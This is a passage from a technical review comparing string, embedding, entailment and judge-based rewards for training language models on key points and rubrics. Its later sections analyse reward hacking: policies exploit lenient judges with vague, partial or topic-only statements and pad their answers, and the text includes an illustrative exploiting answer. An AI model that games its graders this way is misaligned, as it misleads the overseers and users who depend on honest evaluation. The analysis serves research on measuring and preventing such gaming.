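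Rejecting correct paraphrases does more harm if the policy rarely or never uses the accepted wording, because all the rollouts then score 0 on that key point and the policy can't learn from it. Xu and colleagues measured something similar while training on mathematics. Early in training, the rule-based checker found no correct answer among the eight rollouts for 50% of the prompts. When language models re-examined the rollouts, that figure fell to 35%. So for about 15% of the prompts, the policy had produced at least one correct answer but got no signal from it.

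On average, the checker wrongly rejected 20% of all rollouts in this run. The figure may be so high partly because the researchers chose hard training problems, which they identified by models' low pass rates. Problems whose correct answers the checker can't recognise also have low pass rates, so this method probably selects more of them. Trainers who select prompts by low keyword scores run the same risk.

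TinyV sends each answer that the rules reject to a small language model to check again. Gupta and Joshi report that average accuracy after training was 54.46 with this second check and 51.82 without it. The TinyV abstract mentions a gain of up to 10%, but that figure includes results on a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from problems with hard-to-verify answers, where one would expect the second check to help most. Huang and colleagues got a comparable result by combining rules with a language model, which added 2.3 points in mathematics and 3.6 in general science. The science questions were also the ones where the rules missed most of the correct answers.

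These gains are a rough estimate of the loss from false negatives, because the second model may also accept some wrong answers. They suggest a loss of two to four points on short answers, which matters but doesn't make string matching unusable. The partial credit in a coverage reward should reduce the loss, since a rollout that loses credit for one key point because of its wording can still get credit for the others.

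### Training on an incomplete list of answers

Chen and colleagues ran an experiment closer to a keyword reward, because the policy had to produce a word and the reward checked it against a list. They built 2,400 questions from WordNet, each of which gave a definition and an example sentence and asked for one word with that meaning. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote a list of accepted answers for each question. On average, the lists included 50.7% of the WordNet synonyms, and 2,157 of the 2,400 lists omitted at least one.

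They then used GRPO to train pairs of policies that differed only in their reward. One policy in each pair got a reward of 1 for any word on the model-written list, and the other got a reward of 1 for any word in the full WordNet set. The table shows the share of answers to 360 new questions that were in the WordNet set.

| Policy | Before training | Trained on the model-written list | Trained on the full set | Gap in points |
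|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.7% | 72.6% | 91.1% | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.2% | 69.5% | 92.9% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.6% | 61.2% | 93.2% | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74.0% | 70.1% | 96.6% | 26.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 45.1% | 63.7% | 91.9% | 28.2 |

The paper gives two sets of figures for the 3B policy. The first, 72.2% and 91.3%, are averages over three pairs of runs, with a gap of 19.1 points. The team later added three more pairs and used 32 samples per question instead of eight to score the answers more precisely. This gave the 72.6% and 91.1% in the table. The revision is small compared with the variation between the six pairs, whose gaps ranged from 14.7 to 21.8 points. The other rows use three pairs each.

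The 72B model did worse after training on the model-written list than with no training. Using a larger policy did not prevent the harm from a bad list, though the gap was largest for the 14B model.

Rejected synonyms don't account for all 18.5 points, because the lists also contained words that WordNet doesn't accept. Before training, about 26% of the 3B policy's rewarded answers were outside the WordNet set, while only about 11% of its correct answers went unrewarded. The 11% figure is low, even though the lists omitted half of the synonyms, because the policy mostly gave common words and the lists included most of those. Chen and colleagues conclude that the wrongly rewarded answers did more harm than the unrewarded correct ones.

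WordNet served as both the better reward and the test, and it is incomplete, so some answers outside its sets are surely good synonyms. Chen and colleagues argue that the gap would survive even if 70% of the first policy's answers outside the sets were correct and only 10% of the second's were. But with the figures in the table, the two policies would then be at 91.8% and 92.0%, which leaves almost no gap. Such a lopsided split seems unlikely, but the real difference in quality could still be well below 18.5 points.

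A second task avoids this problem. The policy had to name a whole number with a given property, such as a number between 20 and 80 that is divisible by 3 or 5, so the full set of answers was known exactly. The model-written lists were much better here, with 92.6% of the correct numbers and very few wrong ones. Training on them gave 95.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for the full set. The full set's 1.9-point advantage is small but appeared in all six pairs of runs, although in one pair it was only 0.1 points.

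One result also counts against the argument about repeated errors. Chen and colleagues had predicted that training on the model-written list would drive out the correct words it omitted, but those words' share of the 3B policy's correct answers rose slightly, from 11.2% before training to 12.1% afterwards. With the full set as the reward, their share rose more, to 15.6%, so the incomplete list may have held them back a little. The policy trained on the incomplete list also gave no narrower a range of correct answers than the one trained on the full set.

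The design may explain this. The test questions were new, so the policy couldn't have learned which synonyms their lists left out. It could only have learned a general habit, such as using common words more often, and one pass over about 2,000 questions may be too little training for that. If RLVRR's keywords affect wording, the effect is probably also a general habit, such as using textbook terms more often.

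### Signs that the effect may be small

Some of RLVRR's results suggest that its policy isn't restricted to the wording of the references. Jiang and colleagues found that using three references instead of one added only 0.4 points to the average score. If false negatives from paraphrase were a serious problem, the extra references should have helped much more, because they accept more ways to make each point. Most of the difference came from IFEval, where the score fell from 37.7 with three references to 36.1 with one. None of the other four benchmarks fell by more than 0.3 points. A paraphrase problem is unlikely to appear in IFEval, because it tests explicit instructions.

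The similarity and diversity results mentioned earlier support the same conclusion. Self-BLEU, which measures the overlap among several answers to the same prompt, fell from 27.1 for the base model to 24.0 with RLVRR, meaning the answers became more varied. The official instruction-tuned model scored a similar 23.7. The best of five sampled answers also scored higher with RLVRR than with the learned reward model, 33.2 against 30.8.

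These results make it unlikely that the keyword reward severely narrows a policy's range of expression. But they don't measure the false-negative rate, and each could look much the same even if the check rejected many correct paraphrases.

The comparison of references is a weak test because GPT-4o-mini probably wrote all three, and all three may contain "less dense". The benchmarks also measure the finished policy, which may have adopted the accepted wording long before training ended. Gupta and Joshi discuss a related method that rewards the policy for the probability it gives to the reference answer. In one case they mention, adding equivalent answers helped only slightly. This could mean that few correct answers had gone unrewarded, or that the added answers didn't cover the ones that had.

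Embedding similarity reflects meaning more than wording, so a policy that copies the reference's terms and one that paraphrases them can get the same score. Self-BLEU responds to wording, but keywords are only about 15% of a reference, so it would hardly change if a policy wrote "less dense" in all five answers and varied the rest of the text freely.

In a direct test, people would mark which key points each of the policy's own rollouts makes, without seeing the keywords, and the trainers would count how many of those points the string check missed. Sorting the misses by cause would show whether stemming is enough or whether most are restatements. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's errors on the policy's outputs at both the start and the end of training. A fall in the rate of missed paraphrases would be ambiguous, so the test should also include a fixed set of correct answers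 in varied wording and track how likely the policy is to produce each one during training.

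## How does matching by meaning work, and does it accept paraphrases?

A string check accepts only the wordings that someone listed before training. A check on meaning can also accept a paraphrase that nobody listed, such as "takes up more room than the same mass of liquid". To check meaning, trainers can compare embeddings, run an entailment model, or ask a judge whether the answer makes the key point.

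### Three ways to check a key point

| Method | Input | Output | Work per rollout | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | A key point and a sentence from the answer, processed separately | A similarity score, which must reach a threshold | One pass through a small model per sentence | Accepts a sentence on the same subject that makes a different claim |
| Entailment model | The sentence and the key point together | Probabilities that the sentence implies the key point, contradicts it, or does neither | One pass per pair of sentence and key point | Misses a point that needs background knowledge or several sentences |
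| Judge | The question, the whole answer, the key points and instructions | A verdict on each key point, often with a reason | At least one call to a much larger model | Too lenient or too strict, depending on the instructions |

The usual similarity score for two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The cosine similarity of two sentence embeddings is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It measures how closely the sentences are related, so a claim and its denial can score high.

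A key point's negation can have a more similar embedding than its paraphrase does. In a toy model, suppose every word has its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others, and a sentence's embedding is the average of its word vectors. If two sentences have a and b words, with c in common and none repeated, their cosine is c/√(ab). The key point "Ice is less dense than liquid water" has seven words, and its negation only adds "not", so their cosine is 7/√(7 × 8) = 0.94. The paraphrase "Frozen water takes up more room than the same mass of liquid" has 12 words and shares three with the key point, so their cosine is only 3/√(7 × 12) = 0.33, and any threshold low enough to accept it would also accept the negation.

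Real embedding models do better because they process words in context and place "frozen water" near "ice". But they still compress each sentence into one list of numbers, so a "not" can have little effect on the list when two sentences are otherwise similar. Training often makes this worse by giving similar lists to texts that appear in similar contexts or answer the same search query, as a claim and its denial usually do.

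An entailment model processes both texts together, so it can compare "not less dense" directly with "less dense" and detect a contradiction. To measure coverage, it has to test whether the answer implies the key point. Wang and colleagues mention earlier work in which entailment rewards made summaries more faithful, but faithfulness is a test of precision, which requires the source to imply the summary.

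The ice paraphrase implies the density point only for a reader who knows that density is mass divided by volume, and a model trained on everyday sentence pairs may not make that step. It may need examples from the subject, as the radiology model described earlier did. The model also needs a separate pass for each pairing of a sentence with a key point, so two sentences and three key points need six passes, while a 40-sentence report with 20 key points needs 800.

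A judge handles paraphrase well because it can combine sentences and apply background knowledge, but this can also lead it to fill in something the answer never stated. It also takes longer than a keyword search, though the difference was small in the RLVRR timings.

The next table applies the three methods to the paraphrase from the previous section ("Frozen water takes up more room than the same mass of liquid, because bonding between molecules pushes them into a roomy crystal") and to the false answer that negates all three key points. The verdicts are illustrative predictions, not test results.

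| Answer and key point | Embeddings | Entailment model | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, density | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
| Paraphrase, structure | Probably yes | No, because "bonding" is broader than "hydrogen bonds" | Depends on the instructions |
| Paraphrase, expansion | Probably yes | Yes | Yes |
| False answer, all three | Yes, wrongly | No | No |

Embeddings can therefore fix some false negatives, but not the false positives caused by negation. They may still work as a rough training signal, since most rollouts don't negate the reference. An embedding reward also did better than word overlap in the comparison of explanations described earlier. An entailment model or a judge is the safer choice for deciding whether an answer makes a particular point.

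### Rewarding progress through a solution

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to train a policy on mathematics, rewarding it for reaching the intermediate results of a reference solution. These results, called reasoning points, are much like key points. For a word problem about schools, one point might be the equation x + 8 = 11 and a later one its solution, x = 3.

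Google's Gemini 3 Flash extracts the points from each solution. Its instructions request 6 to 12 points, each of which a judge can mark yes or no, with the final answer last. For a solution with n points, the measure of progress is

φ(s) = Σ_i 1(point i is in s)

where s is the set of points that the rollout has reached so far, i runs from 1 to n, and 1(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. A program divides the rollout into segments, and each segment earns the increase in this measure:

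r_t = φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)

Because s is a set, the points can come in any order and repeating one adds no reward. A segment that reaches no new point gets 0, whereas ordinary GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. For text without natural turns, Fu and colleagues divide the token limit into four equal segments, and the judge reads everything up to the end of each one.

A plain count of points can favour the wrong rollout. Suppose a reference solution has five points, the last of which is the final answer. One rollout follows the reference for four points and then gets the answer wrong, so it scores 4. Another solves the problem by a different method, makes none of the intermediate points, and scores 1.

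To prevent this, Fu and colleagues use a second prompt to have Gemini list which points depend on which others. A point then also counts as reached once the rollout has reached every point that depends on it, which they call shortcutting. The correct answer depends on all the earlier points, so the second rollout now scores 5. The segment rewards for a rollout add up to its final value of φ, so only a rollout that reaches the answer can earn the maximum. Fu and colleagues use this to prove that the best policies under the point reward are the same as under a reward for the final answer alone, provided some policy can always reach the answer.

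The practical version is looser than the proof. Under the instructions for listing dependencies, a final answer should not stand in for specific derivations or case analyses. In the instructions' example, following every dependency back from the final answer gives credit for nine of the ten points. A correct solution by another method could therefore score slightly less than one that follows the reference. The quality of the dependency lists is also hard to judge, because their published accuracy figures are identical to those for the points, apparently by mistake.

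Shortcutting helps when a correct answer is marked down for omitting a point it doesn't need, which better matching can't fix. But it only works when a question has a final answer that makes the earlier steps unnecessary. The ice question has no such answer, because a writer can say that ice is less dense than water without explaining the lattice.

### What the judge sees, and how well it tracks progress

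The judge in these experiments is Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model. For each point, it has to quote evidence from the rollout or state that there is none, then give a reason of at most 15 words and a verdict. It may not use the problem or the list of points as evidence, which should make it harder for the judge to credit a point that appears only on the list. The judge also grades each point separately, so a correct intermediate result counts even if the steps before it were wrong.

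To choose these instructions, Fu and colleagues gave a policy between none and all of a reference solution and let it continue. A useful score should be higher where the policy is more likely to finish successfully. Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of items in the same order, was 0.856 with the chosen instructions and 0.768 with a plain list of yes-or-no questions. Ignoring ties, this means the rankings agreed on about 93% and 88% of pairs, respectively. The 0.856 is probably somewhat inflated, because Fu and colleagues chose the instructions to maximise it. It also measures whether the score follows progress, not whether a verdict stays the same after rewording.

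### Results against outcome rewards and fine-tuning

Rewarding points should help most when a problem has many steps. A policy that gets each of 24 steps right 80% of the time, independently, solves the whole problem only 0.5% of the time. A group of 16 rollouts would contain a correct solution about 7% of the time. In the other groups, an outcome reward, which checks only the final answer, would give every rollout 0, even though the rollouts would still vary in how many points they reached.

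Fu and colleagues quantify this with the signal-to-noise ratio of the policy update, its average divided by its standard deviation. If the policy reaches each of n points with probability p once it has reached the earlier ones, the ratio for an outcome reward shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). Under some further conditions, it shrinks only as 1/√n when each rollout gets a single reward for the share of points it reaches, and no faster than 1/log n when each segment has its own reward.

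They tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on GSM-Infinite, which generates word problems of adjustable length. The table shows the percentage of problems the policy solved after equal amounts of training.

| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Final answer only | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Points, one reward per rollout | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
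| Points, separate reward per segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

The point rewards in this table also include the outcome reward. Without it, success on 24-step problems fell from 19.1% to 6.3%, barely above the base model. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, lowered success to 7.1%. The gain therefore depended on both a reliable check of the final answer and a change to the algorithm. A semantic check alone provides neither. Trainers can also change the algorithm for open-ended questions, but those questions have no final answer to check.

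The advantage over outcome rewards was small on more realistic mathematics problems. The next table shows the percentage of problems a four-billion-parameter policy solved in one attempt, including those from two 2025 student competitions, AIME and HMMT.

| Training | Training problems | Test problems | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 41.6 | 51.0 | 34.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.0 | 26.4 | 9.8 | 6.0 |
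| Outcome reward | 20.3 | 44.1 | 56.0 | 35.4 |
| Points plus outcome reward | 25.8 | 45.9 | 53.5 | 37.9 |

Point matching scored 1.8 points higher than the outcome reward on the test problems and 2.5 points higher on HMMT, but 2.5 points lower on AIME. It beat supervised fine-tuning by a very large margin, but the fine-tuning used finished solutions without the reasoning that led to them. This probably made the model lose much of its habit of working through a problem at length, so the comparison is weak evidence about fine-tuning on full reasoning traces.

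The clearest benefit came on 382 problems chosen because the base model failed all 16 attempts at each but could sometimes succeed when given the start of a solution. On these problems, the policy trained on points alone, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The table shows its success rates with a limit of 16,384 tokens, apparently on the same problems.

| Reward | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in eight |
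|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Final answer only | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Points, only in the reference's order | 0.04% | 3.2% |
| Points in any order, no shortcuts | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Points in any order, with shortcuts | 3.5% | 14.8% |

The policy learned nothing from the outcome reward because almost no rollout earned it. The two figures for the reference's order can't both be right, since the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is at most eight times the chance in one. Whichever is wrong, requiring the reference's order removed most of the benefit. Free order also did better in a second run, which had a training limit of 8,192 tokens. Shortcuts made little difference in that run, with 3.9% solved in one attempt with them and 4.1% without.

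A set of points limits repetition without requiring an order, so these results support the earlier suggestion that the limit on repetition mattered more in RLVRR than the order did.

### Checklists of facts

Long factual answers have no single final answer to check, so the reward depends more on the checklist. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called KLCF, which builds its checklist from the base model's own answers. A second model extracts separate claims, and a third compares each claim with Wikipedia. The claims it finds support for go on the checklist, except for duplicates and minor facts.

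During training, the judge marks every fact on the list as consistent with the answer, contradictory to it, or missing from it. With C, K and M as the numbers of each,

recall = C / (C + K + M)

precision = C / (C + K)

reward = (1/3) × recall + (2/3) × precision

Applied to the three key points about ice, with the verdicts again assumed for illustration, the formula gives these rewards:

| Answer | Consistent | Contradictory | Missing | Reward |
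|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, if the judge accepts every point | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Omits structure | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Makes only the density point | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.78 |
| Makes two points and contradicts the third | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| False answer | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.00 |

The false answer, which got full marks from RLVRR, now scores zero. The drawback is that precision is weighted so heavily that an answer with one safe point scores higher than one with two correct points and one error. A policy may therefore learn to say less when its confidence is low.

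This precision also covers only the facts on the list, so it would miss the false claim that ice floats because it contains no salt. KLCF therefore adds a model that estimates the probability that each claim in the answer is true. Li, Wang and colleagues report that a version trained directly from the base model beat all their baselines. But the reward also has terms for general quality, format and length, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the checklist.

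RioRAG, the nugget-based system from Wang and colleagues, rewards only coverage. In the first version of the paper, a model reads the checklist and scores the answer, while the 2026 version counts the nuggets in the answer.

Calculating this reward took 2.32 seconds per training sample when the steps ran one after another, compared with 1.19 seconds for a model that judged the answer against the full documents. Running the steps in parallel reduced the time to 0.98 seconds, and overlapping them with training reduced it to 0.72. Running the steps in parallel doesn't reduce the total computation. A trainer with fixed reference answers could also extract the key points once and reuse them in every pass.

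RioRAG's trained model included 72.8% of the expected facts on LongFact, a test of long factual answers. The best supervised fine-tuning baseline included 63.2%, and the same kind of model trained on a single overall score from a 32-billion-parameter reward model included 54.7%. This favours itemised scoring, although the test counts facts in much the same way as the reward. When Wang and colleagues built the checklist from whole web pages without first extracting nuggets, the share fell to 37.0%, below the 49.6% from a model that was prompted but had no such training. Something other than the quality of the key points may have gone wrong in that run, so the gaps between the variants are only a rough guide.

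### Rubrics written from reference answers

A rubric can include key points along with other criteria, and give each one a weight. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model writes the rubric from a reference answer. If the judge gives each criterion j a verdict c_j of 1 or 0, the reward is

r = Σ_j w_j × c_j / Σ_j w_j

The weight w_j is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for one about avoiding a particular mistake. If density is essential to the ice answer and the other two points are important, an answer that omits the structure scores 1.7/2.4 = 0.71, and one that omits density scores 1.4/2.4 = 0.58. This is closer to how a person would mark the answers than RLVRR's equal weights, which would give both 0.67.

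The paper also tests a version in which the judge reads the weighted criteria and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. The next table compares this version with other ways of training a seven-billion-parameter policy on 3,500 medical prompts. The scores come from 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
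| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no reference or rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge's rating, rubric written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Judge's rating, rubric written from the reference | 35.9% |
| Judge's rating, physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Turning the reference into explicit criteria gained 4.2 points over showing the judge the reference. Rubrics written without a reference did 3.9 points worse, so much of the useful information seems to have come from the reference. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the gain may reflect that model's scoring biases. The judge also gave one overall rating, not a verdict on each key point, so these results support reference-based criteria more than they support judging each point separately.

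Explicit criteria also helped when the judge was a weaker model. Across judges of different sizes, policies trained with rubrics scored between 25.0% and 27.9%, while those trained on plain ratings scored between 22.0% and 25.4%.

Matching by meaning can't fix problems with the criteria themselves, as two example rubrics from the paper show. One is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient, and it requires the response to show that 40 × 65 × 0.3 equals 780 before recommending about 150 units. A judge can accept this calculation in any wording, but a response that justifies the same dose by another sound method would lose credit. The other rubric has seven criteria, although its reference answer is a single sentence, so most of them must come from the question or from the model that wrote the rubric. If one of them is wrong or unnecessary, a judge that understands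 every paraphrase will apply that criterion more consistently.

*Compute as Teacher* has a model write yes-or-no criteria from a reference made by combining the policy's own answers. The paper argues that separate criteria help reward content rather than style. That seems right for differences in wording, but the criteria can still inherit mistakes from the combined reference.

### Do verdicts hold when only the wording changes?

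The training results come from comparing finished models, so they are only indirect evidence that a judge accepts paraphrases. A direct test would be to reword an answer without changing its meaning and see whether the judge's verdict changes.

*reWordBench* (2025) runs such tests on learned reward models by applying 28 transformations to material from RewardBench, where a reward model has to give the better of two answers the higher score. For paraphrases, it instructs a language model to preserve the meaning completely and maintain the style. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes the result as "dramatic drops" in accuracy after small edits that don't affect the meaning. It attributes the drops to reward models that rely on formatting and other accidental features of their training data. It also repeats the test on reward models built from Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5.

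This is good evidence that a neural network's score can depend on wording even when no program compares strings, but it doesn't give a false-negative rate for key points. A reward model rates the quality of a whole answer, while a judge with a key point only has to check whether the answer makes that point. The judge should therefore be more stable, but *reWordBench* doesn't show this. Its paraphrases also keep the style of the original, so they are milder than a change from "less dense" to "takes up more room than the same mass of liquid".

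In tests by Fu and colleagues, the reward based on the probability of the reference answer, mentioned in the previous section, also varied with how the answer was written, for example with different notations for −2/3. This happened even though the reward has no string check. The method matched outcome rewards only when all the answers were whole numbers.

A suitable test for a key-point judge would start with answers that people agree make the point and reword each one in several ways, including some that change the grammar or the point of comparison. The test should also include negated versions, because a judge that accepts everything would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

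Even a good judge can put some pressure on wording during training. In the earlier example, ten rollouts all make the density point, eight with "less dense" and two with a paraphrase. If, for illustration, the judge accepts the usual wording 98% of the time and the paraphrase 90% of the time, with independent errors, all ten get the same reward in 0.98⁸ × 0.9² = 69% of such groups. The policy correctly learns nothing from those groups. String matching would penalise both paraphrases in every group, so semantic matching makes wrong updates much rarer, but it doesn't make them smaller. When the judge rejects exactly one of the ten, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of −3, and a given paraphrase is over five times as likely to be the rejected rollout as a given rollout with the usual wording.

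A capable judge should remove nearly all the errors from inflection, synonyms, abbreviations and word order described in the previous section. It should also handle an answer in another language if it reads that language well. Restatements are less certain, because some require an inference and others are slightly less specific than the key point, such as "bonding" for "hydrogen bonds". A judge therefore probably solves most of the paraphrase problem, and an entailment model or embeddings less of it.

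## How is matching by meaning gamed?

A judge that accepts "takes up more room than the same mass of liquid" in place of "less dense" has to interpret the answer, and it can easily read in more than the answer says. If it often credits vague or incomplete statements, training will make those statements more common. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this by having stronger judges regrade a policy's answers throughout training.

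The study trained on rubrics, which are broader than lists of key points, but most of the criteria resemble key points. In a sample of 500 prompts, presence criteria had 90.2% of the rubric weight. Criteria for stating a fact, listing items or mentioning a topic made up 70.6%, and the rest of the presence criteria covered style and safety disclaimers. The study is therefore the closest evidence on how a policy games a judge that checks key points.

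### Two training judges and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO for five passes over 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt. For each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, with all other settings identical. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers for evaluation but never supplied the reward.

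Before training, the team compared candidate judges' verdicts on the untrained policy's answers with the panel's majority verdict. The table shows the percentage of all verdicts that were wrong in each direction for four of the candidates.

| Judge | Medicine: wrongly credited | Medicine: wrongly refused | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
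| GPT-5-mini | 7.7% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The paper calls these figures false-positive and false-negative rates, but they and the share of correct verdicts add up to 100%, so they are shares of all criteria. The rates in the sense used so far, as shares of the absent or the present criteria, are higher. The untrained policy satisfied roughly 30% of the medical rubrics by weight. If the panel rejected about 70% of the criteria, GPT-4o-mini would have credited about 15% of those and missed about 23% of the ones the panel accepted. Even the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, would have credited about 7% and missed about 11%, though its misses are not necessarily due to paraphrase.

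The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels per subject from medical and science experts. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2 and 80.1, so it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did. The panel is therefore more useful for finding the weak judge's errors than the strong judge's, because when the strong judge and the panel disagree, either could be right.

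### How much of the new credit is wrong?

Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts, and both the training judge and the panel graded the answers. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training judge credits it now but did not credit it 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is

(weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

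Suppose the judge credited only the density point at step 100 but credits all three ice points at step 125. Only the two newly credited points count toward the exploitation rate. If the whole panel rejects one of them, the structure point, and the weights are equal, the rate is 1/2.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
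| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A judge that makes mistakes on untrained answers will also make them on later ones, so an exploitation rate above zero doesn't prove gaming. Assuming again that the panel accepted about 30% of the criteria, roughly 31% of the medical credits GPT-4o-mini gave were already wrong before training, compared with about 15% for GPT-OSS-120B. The strong judge's exploitation rate is therefore close to what its ordinary errors would produce. The steep rise under the weak judge is better evidence of gaming.

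Some of that rise may also reflect a lack of real progress. The exploitation rate is the share of new credits that are wrong, so it rises when correct new credits become rarer, even if the number of wrong ones stays the same. Under the weak medical judge, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising.

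Scores on HealthBench followed a similar path. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. That is a loss of 19% of the gain according to the published scores, although the paper's text says 25%. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.316. Training with the weak judge still produced a better policy than no training, at least as measured by a rubric, but the later training made the policy worse without a corresponding drop in the weak judge's scores.

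Using a larger policy didn't prevent this. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters got higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates under the weak medical judge also began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

### What does a judge wrongly accept?

To find out why the judges gave wrong credit, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from the four runs. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the explanations from the training judge and the panel, then wrote one sentence about the error. A smaller model sorted these sentences into types. The ice answers below are illustrations.

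| Error | Share of cases | Key point | Answer that might get credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound point | 36.0% | Hydrogen bonds hold the molecules in an open lattice | "Hydrogen bonds hold ice together." |
| Inferring content that the answer doesn't state | 34.6% | Ice is less dense than liquid water | "Ice floats because of its density." |
| Accepting a related concept or just the topic | 29.4% | Water expands as it freezes | "The volume of water changes as it freezes." |

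In nearly all the errors on compound points, the criterion required two things and the answer had only one. These errors made up 32.9% of all cases, even though the judge was instructed to refuse credit if any part was missing. Matching on the broad topic accounted for another 21.1%. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much wrong credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training.

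The exact shares are less certain than the patterns, because the instructions to GPT-5.4 assumed that the training judge was wrong and because the types overlap. For example, "Ice floats because of its density" could count as inferred content or as a match on the topic.

The same tolerance lets a judge accept paraphrases. To credit every point in the "roomy crystal" paraphrase from the previous two sections, the judge has to infer that ice is less dense from "takes up more room than the same mass of liquid" and accept "bonding" for "hydrogen bonds". A judge that allows this may also accept "Ice floats because of its density," which doesn't say which substance is denser. The judge can easily overlook the omission because it has the key point in front of it while it reads.

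The candidate judges' error rates partly fit this account. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly refused only 1.0% of the medical criteria but wrongly credited 37.1%. GPT-5-mini wrongly refused fewer than GPT-OSS-120B but wrongly credited more. However, GPT-4o-mini made more of both errors than GPT-OSS-120B, so a better judge can reduce both. The trade-off applies mainly between judges of similar ability.

A policy can exploit this tolerance without access to the keywords. For example, it could answer, "Ice floats because of its density. Hydrogen bonds hold it together, and its volume changes as it freezes." A lenient judge would give this 3 out of 3, while a clear explanation that omits the lattice would get 2 out of 3. GRPO would favour the vague answer. Across many prompts, the policy may learn to mention every likely topic and leave out details it might get wrong.

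### When the judge is right and the answer gets worse

Better matching would fix those errors, but not the other problem that Mahmoud and colleagues found. They compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained policy on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's on 78.4% when they judged without it. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

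| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The policy went from satisfying 27.6% of presence criteria to 42.5%, but slipped from 51.6% to 49.6% on criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. The avoidance criteria had only 8.6% of the weight, so the policy had little to gain from them. Scores rose most on requirements that are easy to meet with a stock phrase or a passing mention, by 34.9 points for safety disclaimers and 23.4 for mentioning a topic, compared with 12.5 for making a specific assertion.

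Extra sentences can never lower coverage, even if they are false or irrelevant. A perfect matcher would not fix this, because it is a limit of coverage as a goal. A rubric can list what a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might be wrong or beside the point.

Mahmoud and colleagues also checked how these measures changed together on the same prompt during training. Satisfaction of presence criteria correlated with answer length (0.53) and the number of factual claims (0.44), more weakly with the number of incorrect claims (0.20), and almost not at all with the share of claims that were incorrect (−0.01). This suggests that the longer answers had more errors mainly because they made more claims, and that each claim was about as reliable as before.

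The fall in factual correctness depends partly on the judges' instructions, and no people rated the answers. The instructions for judging without the rubric tied this rating to the number of false claims, so a longer answer with the same error rate would get a lower mark. They also told the judges to rate a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer. This is a sensible standard for medical advice. On HealthBench prompts, where answers grew only 1.7 times longer, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41.

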